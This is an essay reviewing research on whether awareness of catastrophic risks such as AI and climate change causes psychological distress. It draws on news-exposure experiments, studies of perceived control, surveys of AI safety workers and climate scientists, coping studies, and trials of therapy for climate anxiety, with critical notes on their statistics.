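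The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause them. This counts against the idea that people have a finite pool of worry, at least over a few minutes. It doesn't show whether warnings of extinction divert funding or regulators' attention from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes that kind of diversion from a drop in people's concern.

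Hoes and Gilardi's main results concern judgements of risk, although their second experiment also asked about feelings towards AI. A person can decide that AI is more capable of causing a catastrophe and feel no different, so these results don't necessarily show a rise in fear. Hoes and Gilardi also did not question people again later, so the change in judgements may have faded within days.

*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a study for Clearer Thinking, a website about psychology and decision-making. In October 2025, 403 Americans read about 16 possible problems with AI, including deepfakes, job losses, autonomous weapons and superintelligence. All of them saw a one-sentence definition of each problem, and half also read a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence closed with a warning that it could end all life on Earth.

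Participants rated their general concern about AI before and after reading, but the reported test compares the two groups' average concern about the 16 problems. People who had read the long descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Travis M. concludes that detailed descriptions do not meaningfully increase concern. That is too strong. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is an assumption, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere in the range

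0.14 ± 1.96 × 0.9 × √(1/200 + 1/203) ≈ −0.04 to 0.32

The upper end is 8% of the scale, about as large as the effect Hoes and Gilardi found. Everyone read at least the definitions, so the comparison shows the effect of extra detail, but not of learning about the problems.

A change in people's estimates of risk is even weaker evidence of how distressed they are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard in March 2026. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The survey did not measure mood, so we can't tell whether people who raised their estimates went home frightened or relieved to have met others who took the danger seriously.

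### Why a brief rise in fear is not lasting distress

The anxiety scale Daniel and colleagues used measures how people feel at the moment they answer, so a thriller or a near miss on the motorway could raise the score for an hour. Frightening news would cause weeks of psychological distress only if the fear lasted or more such news arrived before the person had recovered.

Suppose each frightening story raises Denise's anxiety by 10 points, and half of any rise remains a day later. If she reads one story a day, the effects add up. Just after each story, her anxiety will settle at

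10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 10 / (1 − 0.5) = 20

points above its usual level. If she reads one a week, she recovers almost completely each time, and her anxiety after each story is only

10 / (1 − 0.5⁷) ≈ 10.1

points above its usual level. The same story could therefore cause a passing fright in one reader and weeks of strain in another who never stops checking the news. But people often react less to the tenth warning than to the first, which would make the daily total smaller than 20.

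None of the experiments described so far repeated the exposure to find out whether fear builds up or wears off, so they can't rule out a larger effect from years of such news.

### A stop button that people never pressed

In the best-known experiments on control, in the late 1960s, the American psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer played people loud bursts of noise at unpredictable times. The noise was a recording that mixed office machines with voices speaking foreign languages. Glass and Singer told some participants that they could end the noise by pressing a button, but that the researchers would prefer them not to, and gave other participants no button.

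The people who had a button to stop the noise didn't press it, so both groups heard the same noise. Afterwards, everyone worked on puzzles, some of them unsolvable, and then proofread a text. Those who had had the button persisted longer with the unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer errors in the text. Believing that they could stop the noise had helped them.

This doesn't quite show that control reduces distress. Glass and Singer measured persistence and accuracy after the noise, and these may have reflected tiredness or irritation. During the noise, both groups got used to it to a similar degree, judging by their skin conductance. People who had agreed not to press the button might also have felt they had chosen to put up with the noise, which may have made it less frustrating.

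In 1970, James Geer and colleagues tested how a false belief in control affects stress. After a first round of electric shocks, they told some participants that reacting quickly would make the next ones shorter. They then shortened the shocks for everyone, however fast people reacted. Those who believed their reactions had shortened the shocks showed smaller stress responses in their skin. So at least in a laboratory, a belief in control can reduce bodily stress even when it is mistaken.

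### From a noise to a global risk

A person has complete control over a noise if it stops when she presses a button and continues when she doesn't. By the same measure, in the earlier flood example, Denise has a millionth as much control when she acts alone, and even a campaign of many thousands of people has a twentieth as much.

The button also guarantees a way out. The psychologist Suzanne Miller proposed in 1979 that control comforts people because it limits how bad things can get. Someone with a button can bear the present burst because she knows she can stop the next one if it becomes too much. Denise's campaign gives her no such limit, because the sea may still flood her sister's street even if the campaign succeeds. The outcome also depends on governments, companies and millions of other people.

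Someone who doesn't press the button has nothing to feel guilty about, since only she hears the noise. But Denise's inaction could harm other people, so having influence and not using it might make her feel worse, as the responsibility account predicts.

The noise studies are still useful because they show that a belief alone can change how the same event affects people. They may apply more directly to smaller parts of a global problem. For example, Denise can choose when to read the news or move her valuables upstairs before the winter storms, and she will soon see the result.

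### Trials that raise people's sense of influence

Laelia Benoit and colleagues tested something closer to the usual advice in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*. They randomly assigned 1,039 Americans aged 14 to 18 to watch one of three 110-second videos, in which the same teenage actor spoke to the camera. In the hopeful video, she described what she and others had done about climate change, such as persuading the mayor to add bike lanes. In the defeatist one, she said that nobody cared and she didn't know what to do. In the third, she talked about a favourite book.

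The participants answered the same questions before and after the video, and the researchers analysed the 932 who passed an attention check. For each group, they report a statistic, t, for the average change. Dividing t by the square root of the number of people in the group gives the average change in standard deviations of the individual changes:

| Video | Hopefulness about climate change | Belief that one can help | Climate anxiety |
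|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | +0.65 | +0.48 | −0.14 |
| Defeatist | +0.07 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Favourite book | +0.11 | +0.27 | −0.40 |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because individual changes may have varied more in one group than in another. In direct comparisons, the hopeful video did more than either of the other videos to raise hope and the belief that one can help. It did not reduce climate anxiety compared with the video about a book, and it did not make people more likely to say they would act.

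Anxiety scores fell in all three groups, so if Benoit and colleagues had tested only the hopeful video, they might have concluded that it slightly reduced anxiety.

The choice of questionnaire limits what the trial can show. Benoit and colleagues used the Climate Change Anxiety Scale, which measures how often thinking about climate change makes it hard to sleep or concentrate. A typical participant finished the session in under nine minutes, so nobody's sleep had changed. The falls in the scores must have come from something else, such as answering the same questions twice. The scale could easily have failed to detect a brief calming effect from the hopeful video. Without a follow-up, the trial also can't show whether a stronger sense of influence would have made a difference after a few weeks.

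An optimistic message can reduce distress in other ways. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding found that news of progress in cutting carbon emissions made people less distressed but also weakened their motivation to help cut emissions further. Such news makes the danger look smaller, so people could feel better without believing they had any more influence over it.

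### Whether fear creates a belief in influence

If motivated control is right, frightening people about climate change should strengthen their belief that they can do something about it. Hornsey and colleagues reported that their experiment on Americans supported this, but other evidence is mixed. People felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war after watching *The Day After*. *Interindividual differences in environmentally relevant positive trait affect impacts sustainable behavior* summarises earlier experiments in which messages meant to make people afraid of climate change increased their willingness to act, had no effect, or weakened their belief that the recommended actions would work.

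Two measures in Benoit's trial also produced different results. The defeatist video did not raise agreement with "I can help address climate change" any more than the video about a book did. But on a longer questionnaire about hope, including whether people acting alone or together can solve the problem, scores fell in the book group and stayed about the same after the defeatist video. Benoit and colleagues suggest that people found it demoralising to hear about something trivial after answering questions about a crisis. Motivated control could also explain the difference, since being reminded of the danger might have kept people's belief in action from falling. However, the defeatist video did not test the effect of fear alone, because it also showed someone giving up.

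Perhaps fear leads people to believe in action only when action still looks possible. *The Day After* showed people dying slowly after a war that nobody had stopped, which may have made prevention seem hopeless.

Even if fear does lead people to believe they can help, that belief may not make them less distressed. To test this, researchers would have to frighten all the participants, convince a random half that they could help, and compare the two groups' distress over the following weeks. The other half would need equally cheerful material on another subject, to rule out the effect of good news alone. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment on AI. It would be hard to design, because experts disagree about which actions would make AI safer, and the researchers would have to avoid giving people false comfort.

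## People who work on catastrophic risks

People who work on catastrophic risks know more about them than almost anyone else and have more influence over them than most people. For example, someone who tests AI systems for dangerous abilities reads alarming material all day, but can sometimes get a company to fix a problem. If knowing about a risk causes distress, these people should have a lot of it, though feeling able to influence the risk may protect them somewhat.

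The two effects would partly cancel out, so the average mood of people in this work can't show how large either one is. People who were already frightened may also be drawn to the work, and those who find it unbearable may leave. And as in any job, deadlines, managers and rivals can make people miserable.

### The 2026 survey

The most detailed recent figures come from a survey by Spencer Greenberg's team at Clearer Thinking. Greenberg described the results in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers tackling global problems. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Most were aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years.

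Very few respondents showed signs of generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, but most found the work psychologically hard. The median respondent ticked six difficulties on a list.

| Difficulty | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Switching off from work | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome, the fear of not being good enough for one's job | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
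| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties | 28% |
| Fear of death, one's own or other people's | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said these difficulties did at least moderate harm to their effectiveness, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

The sample was small. Rodriguez puts it at about 80 people, and even if they had been a random sample, the margin of error for the 54% would be

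1.96 × √(0.54 × 0.46 / 80) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percentage points either way. The order of the items between 54% and 60% therefore means little.

They were not a random sample, either. In a recruitment notice on the Effective Altruism Forum, Clearer Thinking said the survey was about psychological challenges in high-impact work and what people found helpful, so people who had never had such challenges had less reason to take part. The notice also invited people who had left this kind of work, which helps because a survey of current staff would miss anyone the work had driven out. But people who have left may no longer read the forum.

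The list probably raised the figures too, as lists of worries did in the research on teenagers and nuclear war. While 22% ticked fear of death, only about 9% mentioned it when asked to describe their difficulties in their own words. About 13% mentioned loneliness or trouble with relationships, though around 30% had ticked loneliness and around 30% had ticked trouble with relationships.

Another flaw is that the survey asked how difficult the work had been for people's mental health but offered no answer for those whose mental health had improved. This may have made the work look worse for people than it is. A couple of respondents objected, saying the work had relieved their hopelessness. Others wrote that their anxiety had fallen once they started working on the problem.

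These reports of relief are what people who recommend action would expect, and they deserve some weight because they come from people who have tried it. But Greenberg and Rodriguez don't say how many respondents reported relief. People may also take up this work when they are most alarmed, in which case many would have calmed down anyway. Those who felt worse after starting are more likely to have left.

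### Guilt and the feeling of being needed

More than half of the respondents reported guilt, as one would expect if the responsibility account is right. One wrote that because the world's needs are practically unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

In the 80,000 Hours episode, Rodriguez traced some of her guilt to feeling that she might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She thought that believing she was playing a small part would be more accurate and kinder to herself. Greenberg agreed that a person who felt unable to make any difference might feel "off the hook". But he doubted that feeling less special was the best way to reduce guilt, and preferred to ask whether she had broken any moral standard.

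Their conversation describes how influence could become a burden, but it doesn't show how often this happens. That would require comparing guilt among survey respondents who thought their work mattered a great deal with guilt among those who thought it mattered less, and Greenberg gave no such comparison.

Rodriguez also spoke to a couple of therapists who mainly treat people working on these risks. They said some patients had felt excited at first because they had learned something important that few others took seriously. These patients then felt a constant low-level sense of emergency and checked the news compulsively, and after some years many swung between overwork and collapse. Others lost hope as the problem turned out to be harder than they had thought. Patients also fell out with friends over questions such as whether it is acceptable to work for a leading AI company, and agonised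 over whether to have children.

Therapists see only people who seek therapy, so this sequence may not be typical. Ramaiz (2026), in *Nominate a therapist to be trained to work with AI researchers*, adds that few therapists understand what AI researchers are dealing with, and that these patients spend their first sessions explaining their jobs. Ramaiz, a clinician, is setting up a directory of specially trained therapists and so has an interest in making this claim.

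### The risk or the job

A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum used Greenberg's survey as evidence about people working on AI safety. The survey also covered people who work in animal welfare or organise the effective altruism community, and its recruitment notice mentioned climate change and global health. The post's author acknowledged this in a footnote, and assumed that AI safety workers were much the same as the other respondents or slightly worse off.

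In the discussion that followed, Zsolt Kelly Bene questioned whether catastrophe had much to do with the strain, arguing that ambitious young people who work long hours and compete for status have similar problems in other fields, and that it is flattering to believe you suffer because your work is so important. To support this, Kelly Bene compared the survey with figures on early-career academics that a chatbot had found.

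Most of the academic figures measure something different from the survey's:

| Greenberg's survey | Early-career academics | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 54% reported anxiety or worry | 17% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of anxiety | Ordinary worry is far more common than clinical symptoms |
| 29% reported hopelessness or depression | 24% of PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression | A person can feel hopeless without being clinically depressed |
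| 68% had trouble switching off | 49% of PhD students said their university had a long-hours culture | The second question is about the university |
| 45% had considered cutting back or leaving | 51% of postdoctoral researchers had considered leaving because of work-related mental-health concerns | Cutting back is a smaller step than leaving |

The 17% and 24% figures both come from a meta-analysis of research on PhD students. Kelly Bene described it as covering nine studies and 15,626 students, but those totals are only for anxiety. The depression figure comes from 16 studies of 23,469 students.

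The survey's findings on clinical disorders are more comparable to these two figures. Very few of Greenberg's respondents showed signs of an anxiety or depressive disorder, while roughly a fifth of the PhD students had clinically significant symptoms. People who work on catastrophic risks and similar problems therefore seem to be doing better than PhD students, but Greenberg gave no percentage, and the studies may have used different cutoffs.

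Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the same figures. Academic jobs are badly paid and insecure, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are still about as distressed as academics, something else must be upsetting them, and the risk itself is an obvious candidate.

Kelly Bene replied that many AI safety jobs are insecure too. Organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many lasting only a few months. AI safety organisations had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025, according to an estimate that was probably too low. One programme followed up 18 fellows five months after their funding extensions ended and found that three were unemployed. Bene concluded that a familiar kind of labour market might explain a significant part of the distress, but did not rule out that the risk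 also contributed.

The survey gives this view some support. The difficulties respondents reported most often were ones a junior lawyer might also report, and fear of death ranked last. But the risk could also cause these ordinary-looking problems. Someone may be unable to stop thinking about her job because her contract ends in March, or because she thinks millions of lives depend on her work.

Researchers could compare people on short fellowships with people in permanent AI safety jobs, who should be much less strained if job insecurity is the main cause. They could also compare people in similar AI jobs who disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Either comparison would help settle the dispute, which is now mostly about which explanation sounds more plausible.

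### Earlier surveys of effective altruists

Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the best ways to help others, and many of its members work on AI or other catastrophic risks. Wise, Low and Darnell (2025) argue in *Positive effects of EA on mental health* that the movement does most of its members no psychological harm. In the movement's large general survey of 2022, most respondents said that taking part had improved their mental health or made no difference.

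Most of the figures on distress come from smaller surveys about mental health. One of these, in 2021, recruited members who were struggling and excluded four people who said they were not. Of those who answered a question about what they could use support with, 66% chose anxiety and 60% chose depression. These percentages describe people with mental-health problems and would be badly misleading as estimates for the whole community.

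The general survey is better evidence but has the opposite problem, because people who had a bad time and left were unlikely to fill it in, as Wise and colleagues acknowledge. In the discussion below the article, Catherine Low pointed out that if many people had been harmed and left within a few years, those who remained longest should have been the most positive. Instead, newer members reported slightly more benefit. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but it would miss people who left within weeks, and long-standing members may have grown more tired of the work.

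The survey also asked people to judge an effect for themselves, and people tend to think well of activities they have chosen. Staff of the community's own health team wrote the article, which gives them a reason to look for good news, although Low had expected worse results because community members so often came to the team with problems.

Members who focused on the long-term future, which usually means preventing human extinction, did not differ significantly in their answers from those who focused on present problems such as poverty. This suggests that thinking about extinction is not much harder on people than thinking about poverty. But the analysis was quick, and the data come from 2022, before public alarm about AI surged.

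### Climate scientists in Chile

In *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*, Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 249 people who research climate change in Chile, 144 of them natural scientists and 105 social scientists. They defined climate anxiety as emotional distress about the expected effects of climate change, then asked participants how often they felt it. About 47% said frequently or every day.

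The same scientists scored much lower on a shortened Climate Change Anxiety Scale, averaging 1.94 out of 5. Only 2% said that thinking about climate change almost always or always made it hard to sleep, and 4% said the same about concentrating. A larger share, 11%, almost always or always felt like crying about it.

Their average was higher than the 1.40 that Ogunbode and colleagues found in young British people. The difference is weak evidence about the effect of expert knowledge, because Chile has had a long drought and severe fires, the researchers used a Spanish translation, and they had no comparison group of Chileans in other jobs. One of the impairment items was about friends saying that the person thinks about climate change too much, which many climate scientists might hear simply because of their work.

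Scientists with more than ten years in the field were less anxious than those with less than two, averaging 1.70 compared with 1.98. The opposite would be expected if bad news did cumulative damage. The difference was in thoughts and feelings; there was no clear difference in how far climate anxiety interfered with daily life.

Something other than experience may explain why senior scientists were calmer. Older scientists were less anxious in general, and those who found the subject unbearable may have moved to another. Sapiains and colleagues suggest two further explanations. Senior scientists are more often invited onto public committees, which might calm them by making them feel more effective. Or they may come to believe that a scientist's job is only to produce knowledge, and so stop expecting to influence what governments do with it and feel less responsible for it. The survey didn't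 measure either belief.

### Burnout and belonging among activists

Activists usually have less expert knowledge than scientists, but they are more likely to feel responsible for changing the outcome. Burnout is exhaustion that leaves people unmotivated or unable to continue, and writers on social movements consider it a common reason that activists leave a movement.

Paul Gorski and colleagues interviewed 17 American animal-rights activists who had burned out. They burned out partly because they felt so strongly about animal suffering, and partly because people in the movement fought with each other and expected self-sacrifice. So even when a cause is harrowing, knowing about the harm may be only part of why activists burn out. The study was not designed to measure how common burnout is, and it had no comparison group of activists who had not burned out.

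Activism may also give people friends and a purpose while exhausting them. That might be why the British activists in Thompson and colleagues' study had better general wellbeing than other young people but said climate change interfered more with their lives.

People often mention friends and purpose when explaining why they stay. Wise and colleagues cite interviews from 2021 with about 20 organisers of effective altruism groups, whose main reasons for staying included friendship, help with careers, wanting to have an impact, and recognition. Low, who has also been a climate activist, suggests that choosing one problem to work on can give people permission to stop worrying about all the others. A person who joins an AI safety group may, for instance, feel less guilty about her carbon emissions. Most of these benefits don't depend on whether the work succeeds, or on believing that it will.

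Friendships with colleagues can also make the work harder to escape. Many AI researchers live in the San Francisco Bay Area, and Greenberg described social events there where every conversation was about AI. Several survey respondents advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field. Someone whose friends are all colleagues may lose them if she burns out and leaves.

### People outside the field who fear AI

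Most people who fear an AI catastrophe have no professional influence over it, which makes them more like Martin than like Greenberg's respondents. Researchers have done little systematic work on their distress, so the evidence comes mainly from therapists and what people write online.

Coleman (2026) reports in *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat* that therapists are hearing more about AI. Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told *The New York Times* that clients' fears about it had become a regular part of her working day, "even [with] my clients who are not working in tech". She said she had never seen an existential threat like it in her career. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, called the uncertainty over whether new technology will help or harm people "techistential dread".

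These reports show that some people bring fear of AI to therapy, but not how many do or whether AI made them ill. A client who has always been anxious may talk about AI this year because it is in the news, as she might have talked about the pandemic in 2020. Silicon Valley is also unusual in that even people outside the industry are likely to have friends or spouses in it. And "fears about AI" may be fears of losing a job, which call for different help than fears of extinction.

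Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, collected 2,428 posts from two Reddit communities, one about the dangers of AI and one for people who feel addicted to chatbots. They used language models to assign each post a main theme. Their table of themes covers 1,185 posts, fewer than half of those collected. Of these, 146 (12%) were mainly about existential risk or AI systems escaping human control.

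One young person wrote of being "genuinely terrified" after following experts' discussions of AI risk. The writer feared for their family, panicked about dying young, and wondered what the point of living was. This is close to a pure case of the awareness pathway, and it includes two of Tillich's anxieties, death and meaninglessness.

Zhu and colleagues conclude from posts like this that, for some users, exposure to talk of AI risk is "sufficient to trigger panic". A post can't establish that, because the writer may already have been anxious or depressed. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that they can't tell whether AI causes distress or amplifies an existing vulnerability.

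The 12% doesn't measure how common such fear is, either, because it depends on which communities the researchers chose. People who are untroubled, or who cope by avoiding the subject, have little reason to post on a forum about AI dangers. Zhu and colleagues also used software to score the posts for emotion, and found more fear in the group of themes that included existential risk than in those about addiction. But the scores are based on wording, so a calm argument that AI threatens human survival could score high on fear, and anyone too frightened to write about the subject would be missing from the data.

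## Ways of coping and trials of treatment

Few people seek professional help for distress about global risks. *Exploring climate change-related emotional experiences in Scottish students and the British public* (Hill-Harding, 2026) reports answers from 823 students at the University of Glasgow. Of these, 21 (2.6%) had ever sought professional help for the effects of climate change on their mental health, and about one in eight said they would like to in future.

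### What people do unprompted

The Glasgow students described in their own words how they handled their feelings about climate change. Many sought relief by distracting themselves with books or coursework, skipping climate stories, or trying not to feel anything. Others did something constructive, such as volunteering, challenging wasteful habits or reading about solutions. Some talked to like-minded friends, meditated, or took hope from activists they admired.

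Some had given up, including one woman who had started eating meat again because she no longer expected anything to change. A few described binge eating, smoking or thoughts of dying. Anyone who has thoughts of dying needs help quickly, even if their fears about the climate are well founded.

Most of the students who avoided the subject did not deny the danger. One followed the news avidly but limited how many stories about climate change she read because they overwhelmed her. A questionnaire that measured only how often people avoid climate news would group her with people who avoid it because they refuse to believe it. Hill-Harding also classed 161 students as ambivalent about climate change, with no need to cope with it.

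When asked what set off strong feelings, 167 students mentioned information about climate change, nearly always news or documentaries. Another common answer was injustice, especially inaction by people in power. The students were volunteers and nearly three-quarters were women, so these numbers may not apply to other groups. Hill-Harding suggests that people resign themselves after other strategies fail, but each student answered only once, and testing this would require repeated surveys.

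### Ojala's studies of Swedish children and adolescents

In a study published in 2012, Maria Ojala gave questionnaires to 293 Swedish 12-year-olds to measure how different ways of coping with climate change related to their mood. Some items described problem-focused coping, such as looking for things one can do about climate change. Others described playing down the threat, or meaning-focused coping, such as trusting scientists or reflecting that more people now take the problem seriously.

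Children who used more problem-focused coping did more for the environment but had more negative feelings in everyday life. They also worried more about climate change, and this worry statistically explained the link between their coping and their negative feelings. Children who used more meaning-focused coping had fewer negative feelings, were more satisfied with life, and were also more engaged with the environment. Among the children most focused on solving the problem, those who also found meaning or hope had fewer negative feelings.

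Ojala's 2013 study of 321 adolescents also found that problem-focused coping was associated with more negative feeling, and meaning-focused coping with better wellbeing. Léger-Goodes, Herba and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of a Creative Arts and Philosophical Inquiry Intervention* that children who rely on problem-focused coping alone can come to feel responsible for a problem they can't solve.

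These studies were cross-sectional, so worry may have led the children to look for solutions, and cheerful children may find it easier to trust scientists. Some of the link between meaning-focused coping and optimism also comes from the questionnaire, because it counts trusting others to solve the problem as coping, and that trust is already a kind of optimism.

Still, Ojala's results matter for the question of influence, because people can use meaning-focused coping without having any influence over the problem. Martin, who thinks he can do nothing about the sea, could take comfort from the number of engineers working on flood defences. If the link between this kind of coping and wellbeing is causal, he could feel better without believing, like Denise, that his own efforts make a difference.

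It is unclear how many young people cope in this way. Hill-Harding reports that adolescents in the Swedish studies mainly used meaning-focused coping, while Léger-Goodes and colleagues write that most children avoid the subject or play down the threat. The difference could come from age, country or the wording of the questionnaires.

### Feeling better, seeing the risk accurately and continuing to act

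A way of coping can serve one of these aims and harm another. Avoidance, for example, brings quick relief, as when Martin feels better within seconds of changing the channel. It may help him less over months, since Léger-Goodes and colleagues cite research in which children who avoided the subject had more symptoms of anxiety. But anxious children also have more reason to avoid it, so this doesn't show that avoidance made them worse.

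Avoidance would distort Martin's view of the risk if he told himself that scientists exaggerate, but missing tonight's report will hardly change what he knows about sea-level rise if he is already well informed. Playing down the threat also seems to be the form of avoidance that goes with inaction, as it did in Ojala's studies. A campaigner who takes a fortnight off from the news is still campaigning, and the break may help them continue for longer.

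Constant news checking can feel responsible, but Spencer Greenberg, speaking to 80,000 Hours, compared it to how a friend handles his fear of flying. The friend flies regularly but remains terrified. He studies the weather forecasts and flies only when conditions are perfect, so he never learns that flying is safe without the checking, and his fear persists.

Luisa Rodriguez pointed out in reply that global risks are dangerous in a way that flying is not. She still thought the comparison held, because following every development in AI does not make anyone safer. This seems right for most readers, but not for someone on a flood plain during a storm, who needs to follow the warnings.

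Checking also teaches people less than they might expect. Greenberg guessed that at least 97% of the time, a frightening article reminds readers of a danger they already knew about. That guess may be too high for a field that changes as fast as AI, but someone who has read one good summary in the morning will probably learn little from two more hours of social media. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends one story a day, and advises people who work on AI to choose a few sources they trust. People can stop looking more easily when they know these sources will report anything important.

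In a separate survey of 303 British adults, Hill-Harding found that people tended to report more climate anxiety for news of climate catastrophes and less for news of advances in green energy. Several Glasgow students deliberately followed bad news with something about solutions, and said this gave them hope and ideas for what to do. In the 32-country study, however, people who heard more about solutions were no less anxious. Someone who read only good news would also end up with a distorted view of the risk.

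Collective action is the strategy most likely to keep people acting, because a group provides company, deadlines and people who notice when someone stops coming. Its effect on distress is uncertain, given the mixed correlations and accounts of burnout. Hill-Harding describes interviews in which climate-concerned adults in Poland associated organised activism with belonging and a sense of power. They made individual changes, such as travelling sustainably, more to relieve guilt.

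The ten students in Regener (2025, in *Climate emotions*) found it helpful to take action, make sense of the situation, accept it and connect with what mattered to them. Regener also warns that action leads some people to demand too much of themselves. Campaigners learn a good deal about the science and politics of a risk, but a group that needs volunteers has a reason to exaggerate both the danger and its chances of reducing it. Members who hear only from each other may not notice the exaggeration.

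### Therapy when the danger is real

Cognitive behavioural therapy, or CBT, treats anxiety by changing both how people think and what they do. In one common exercise, the patient weighs the evidence for a frightening thought. Greenberg's example on 80,000 Hours was someone who gets no reply to a text and concludes that a friend no longer likes them. People often feel better afterwards because the thought turns out to be exaggerated.

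Greenberg considers the exercise unhelpful for people who have already thought hard about a global risk and concluded that it is grave. Weighing the evidence again may leave them just as frightened, and a therapist who keeps suggesting it may seem not to believe them.

Some of the patient's thoughts are still worth testing. A person who has good reason to fear an AI catastrophe can still be wrong to think that it is certain, that decent people never take time off, or that being miserable helps. Greenberg argued that anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident, and that even a modest chance of success leaves something worth working for. This argument gives the patient a reason not to despair, even if the risk is serious.

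Some patients resist treatment because they think the therapist wants to remove their fear altogether. David Burns, who helped popularise CBT, asks them to imagine a dial that controls how strongly they feel each emotion, and say where they would set it. Rodriguez said she would turn her fear down a long way, but not to zero. The question suits fear of global risks because the patient and therapist can agree on a goal without agreeing on how much fear the risk deserves.

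For hopelessness, Greenberg recommended behavioural activation, an established treatment for depression. Patients list things they used to enjoy, predict how much they will enjoy each one, do it, and compare the result with the prediction. They usually enjoy it more than they expected. They can do this without first settling whether humanity will survive. Greenberg took the treatment as support for finding a problem and working on it, but it covers any worthwhile or pleasant activity, so it supports going for a walk with a friend at least as well as campaigning.

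Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) depends less on whether a frightening thought is true. Suppose Denise lies awake thinking that her sister's street will flood. Instead of arguing about the odds, an ACT therapist might help her notice the thought when it returns and let the dread come and go without fighting it. The therapist would then ask what she wants to do for her sister this week, such as phoning her or going to a meeting about the sea wall. In ACT, "acceptance" means facing facts and feelings, not giving up on changing anything.

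A weakness of this approach is that the belief may be wrong. A therapist does not serve a patient well by helping him live with the conviction that the world will end in March without ever questioning it.

### The Swedish trial of online therapy

Lindhe, Bengtsson and colleagues (2023) tested an adapted form of CBT on 60 adults aged 23 to 73. They randomly assigned 30 to eight weeks of online therapy and 30 to a waiting list.

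Lindhe, Berg and colleagues (2024) describe the programme, ClimateCope, in *Experiences of undergoing internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy for climate change-related distress*. It has 15 modules of reading, exercises and worksheets. Everyone took the first and last, and the researchers chose others to suit each person's symptoms and wishes. The material explicitly avoided questioning the reality or scale of the climate crisis. It treated painful feelings as understandable, taught ways of handling them and encouraged people to act on their values. Supervised psychology students served as therapists and sent written feedback every week.

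After eight weeks, the therapy group was doing better than the waiting-list group on four measures. The table gives each difference in standard deviations (*d*).

| Outcome | Advantage of the therapy group (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Depression | 0.87 |
| Stress | 0.76 |
| Quality of life | 0.79 |
| Climate distress | 0.79 |
| Anxiety, insomnia, alcohol use, pro-environmental behaviour | No significant difference |

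If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.79 means that a randomly chosen person from the therapy group would have a better score than a randomly chosen person from the waiting list about 71% of the time. That is a large benefit, but 60 people cannot establish its size very precisely. An approximate 95% range for climate distress is

0.79 ± 1.96 × √(1/30 + 1/30 + 0.79²/120) ≈ 0.26 to 1.32

so the true effect could be anything from small to very large.

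The treatment for climate anxiety (*klimatångest* in Swedish) had no significant effect on general anxiety. This is odd, but with only 30 people in each group, a difference of less than about half a standard deviation would usually not be significant. The researchers also go too far when they conclude that the therapy relieved distress without reducing pro-environmental behaviour, because they could have missed a moderate fall in a trial this small.

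The waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it received no attention from a therapist, and some may have put off helping themselves because they expected treatment. The trial therefore can't show whether the material about climate change added anything to ordinary CBT for depression and stress. The researchers also didn't measure how able patients felt to affect the climate, so the trial can't show whether a change in that feeling explains why they felt better.

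The long-term results are also uncertain. A year after treatment, the researchers sent all 60 people another questionnaire, and 23 completed it. By then, the people on the waiting list had been able to take the programme too, so there was no untreated group for comparison.

Nine of the 23 agreed to an interview. Lindhe and colleagues report that many still felt much the same about climate change but handled the feeling differently. One woman described "a sober concern" in place of her former "doomsday panic". Several had realised that their suffering did nothing for the climate. Some now did more, including one who had finally become an activist, while others did less, and one had turned down volunteer work to keep her commitments manageable. So the programme did not seem to help everyone by making them more active.

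In the interviews, some people also said that the pace was too fast or that they wanted to talk to a therapist instead of exchanging messages. All nine interviewees had improved during treatment, and the interviewer had helped create the programme and was one of its therapists, so the interviews may not reflect the views of people who gained little from it.

### Programmes in schools and universities

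A trial in Ireland raised teenagers' readiness to act on climate change, and their anxiety rose as well. *A randomized controlled trial of the effect of a nature-based intervention* (Glynn, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) recruited 86 girls aged 15 and 16 at one school. Half received weekly AI-written messages that taught them about climate change and urged them to act. After four weeks they went on a half-day trip to plant trees, restore a river and spend time in a forest. The other half had their usual lessons.

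"Climate capability" covers understanding of climate change, motivation to act, and appreciation of the need for collective action. It rose by 8.2 points more in the programme group than in the comparison group. Eco-anxiety also increased relative to the comparison group, by 7.2 points on the Hogg scale, which runs from 0 to 39. It rose from 7.7 to 13.4 among girls in the programme and fell from 6.7 to 5.0 among the others. The girls in the programme ruminated more, felt more nervous and worried more about their own impact on the planet. Their scores on the part of the scale that covers problems such as poor sleep did not clearly change.

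Girls whose capability rose more also tended to become more anxious, with a correlation of 0.485. Part of this correlation reflects the difference between the two groups, but the published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.36 within the groups.

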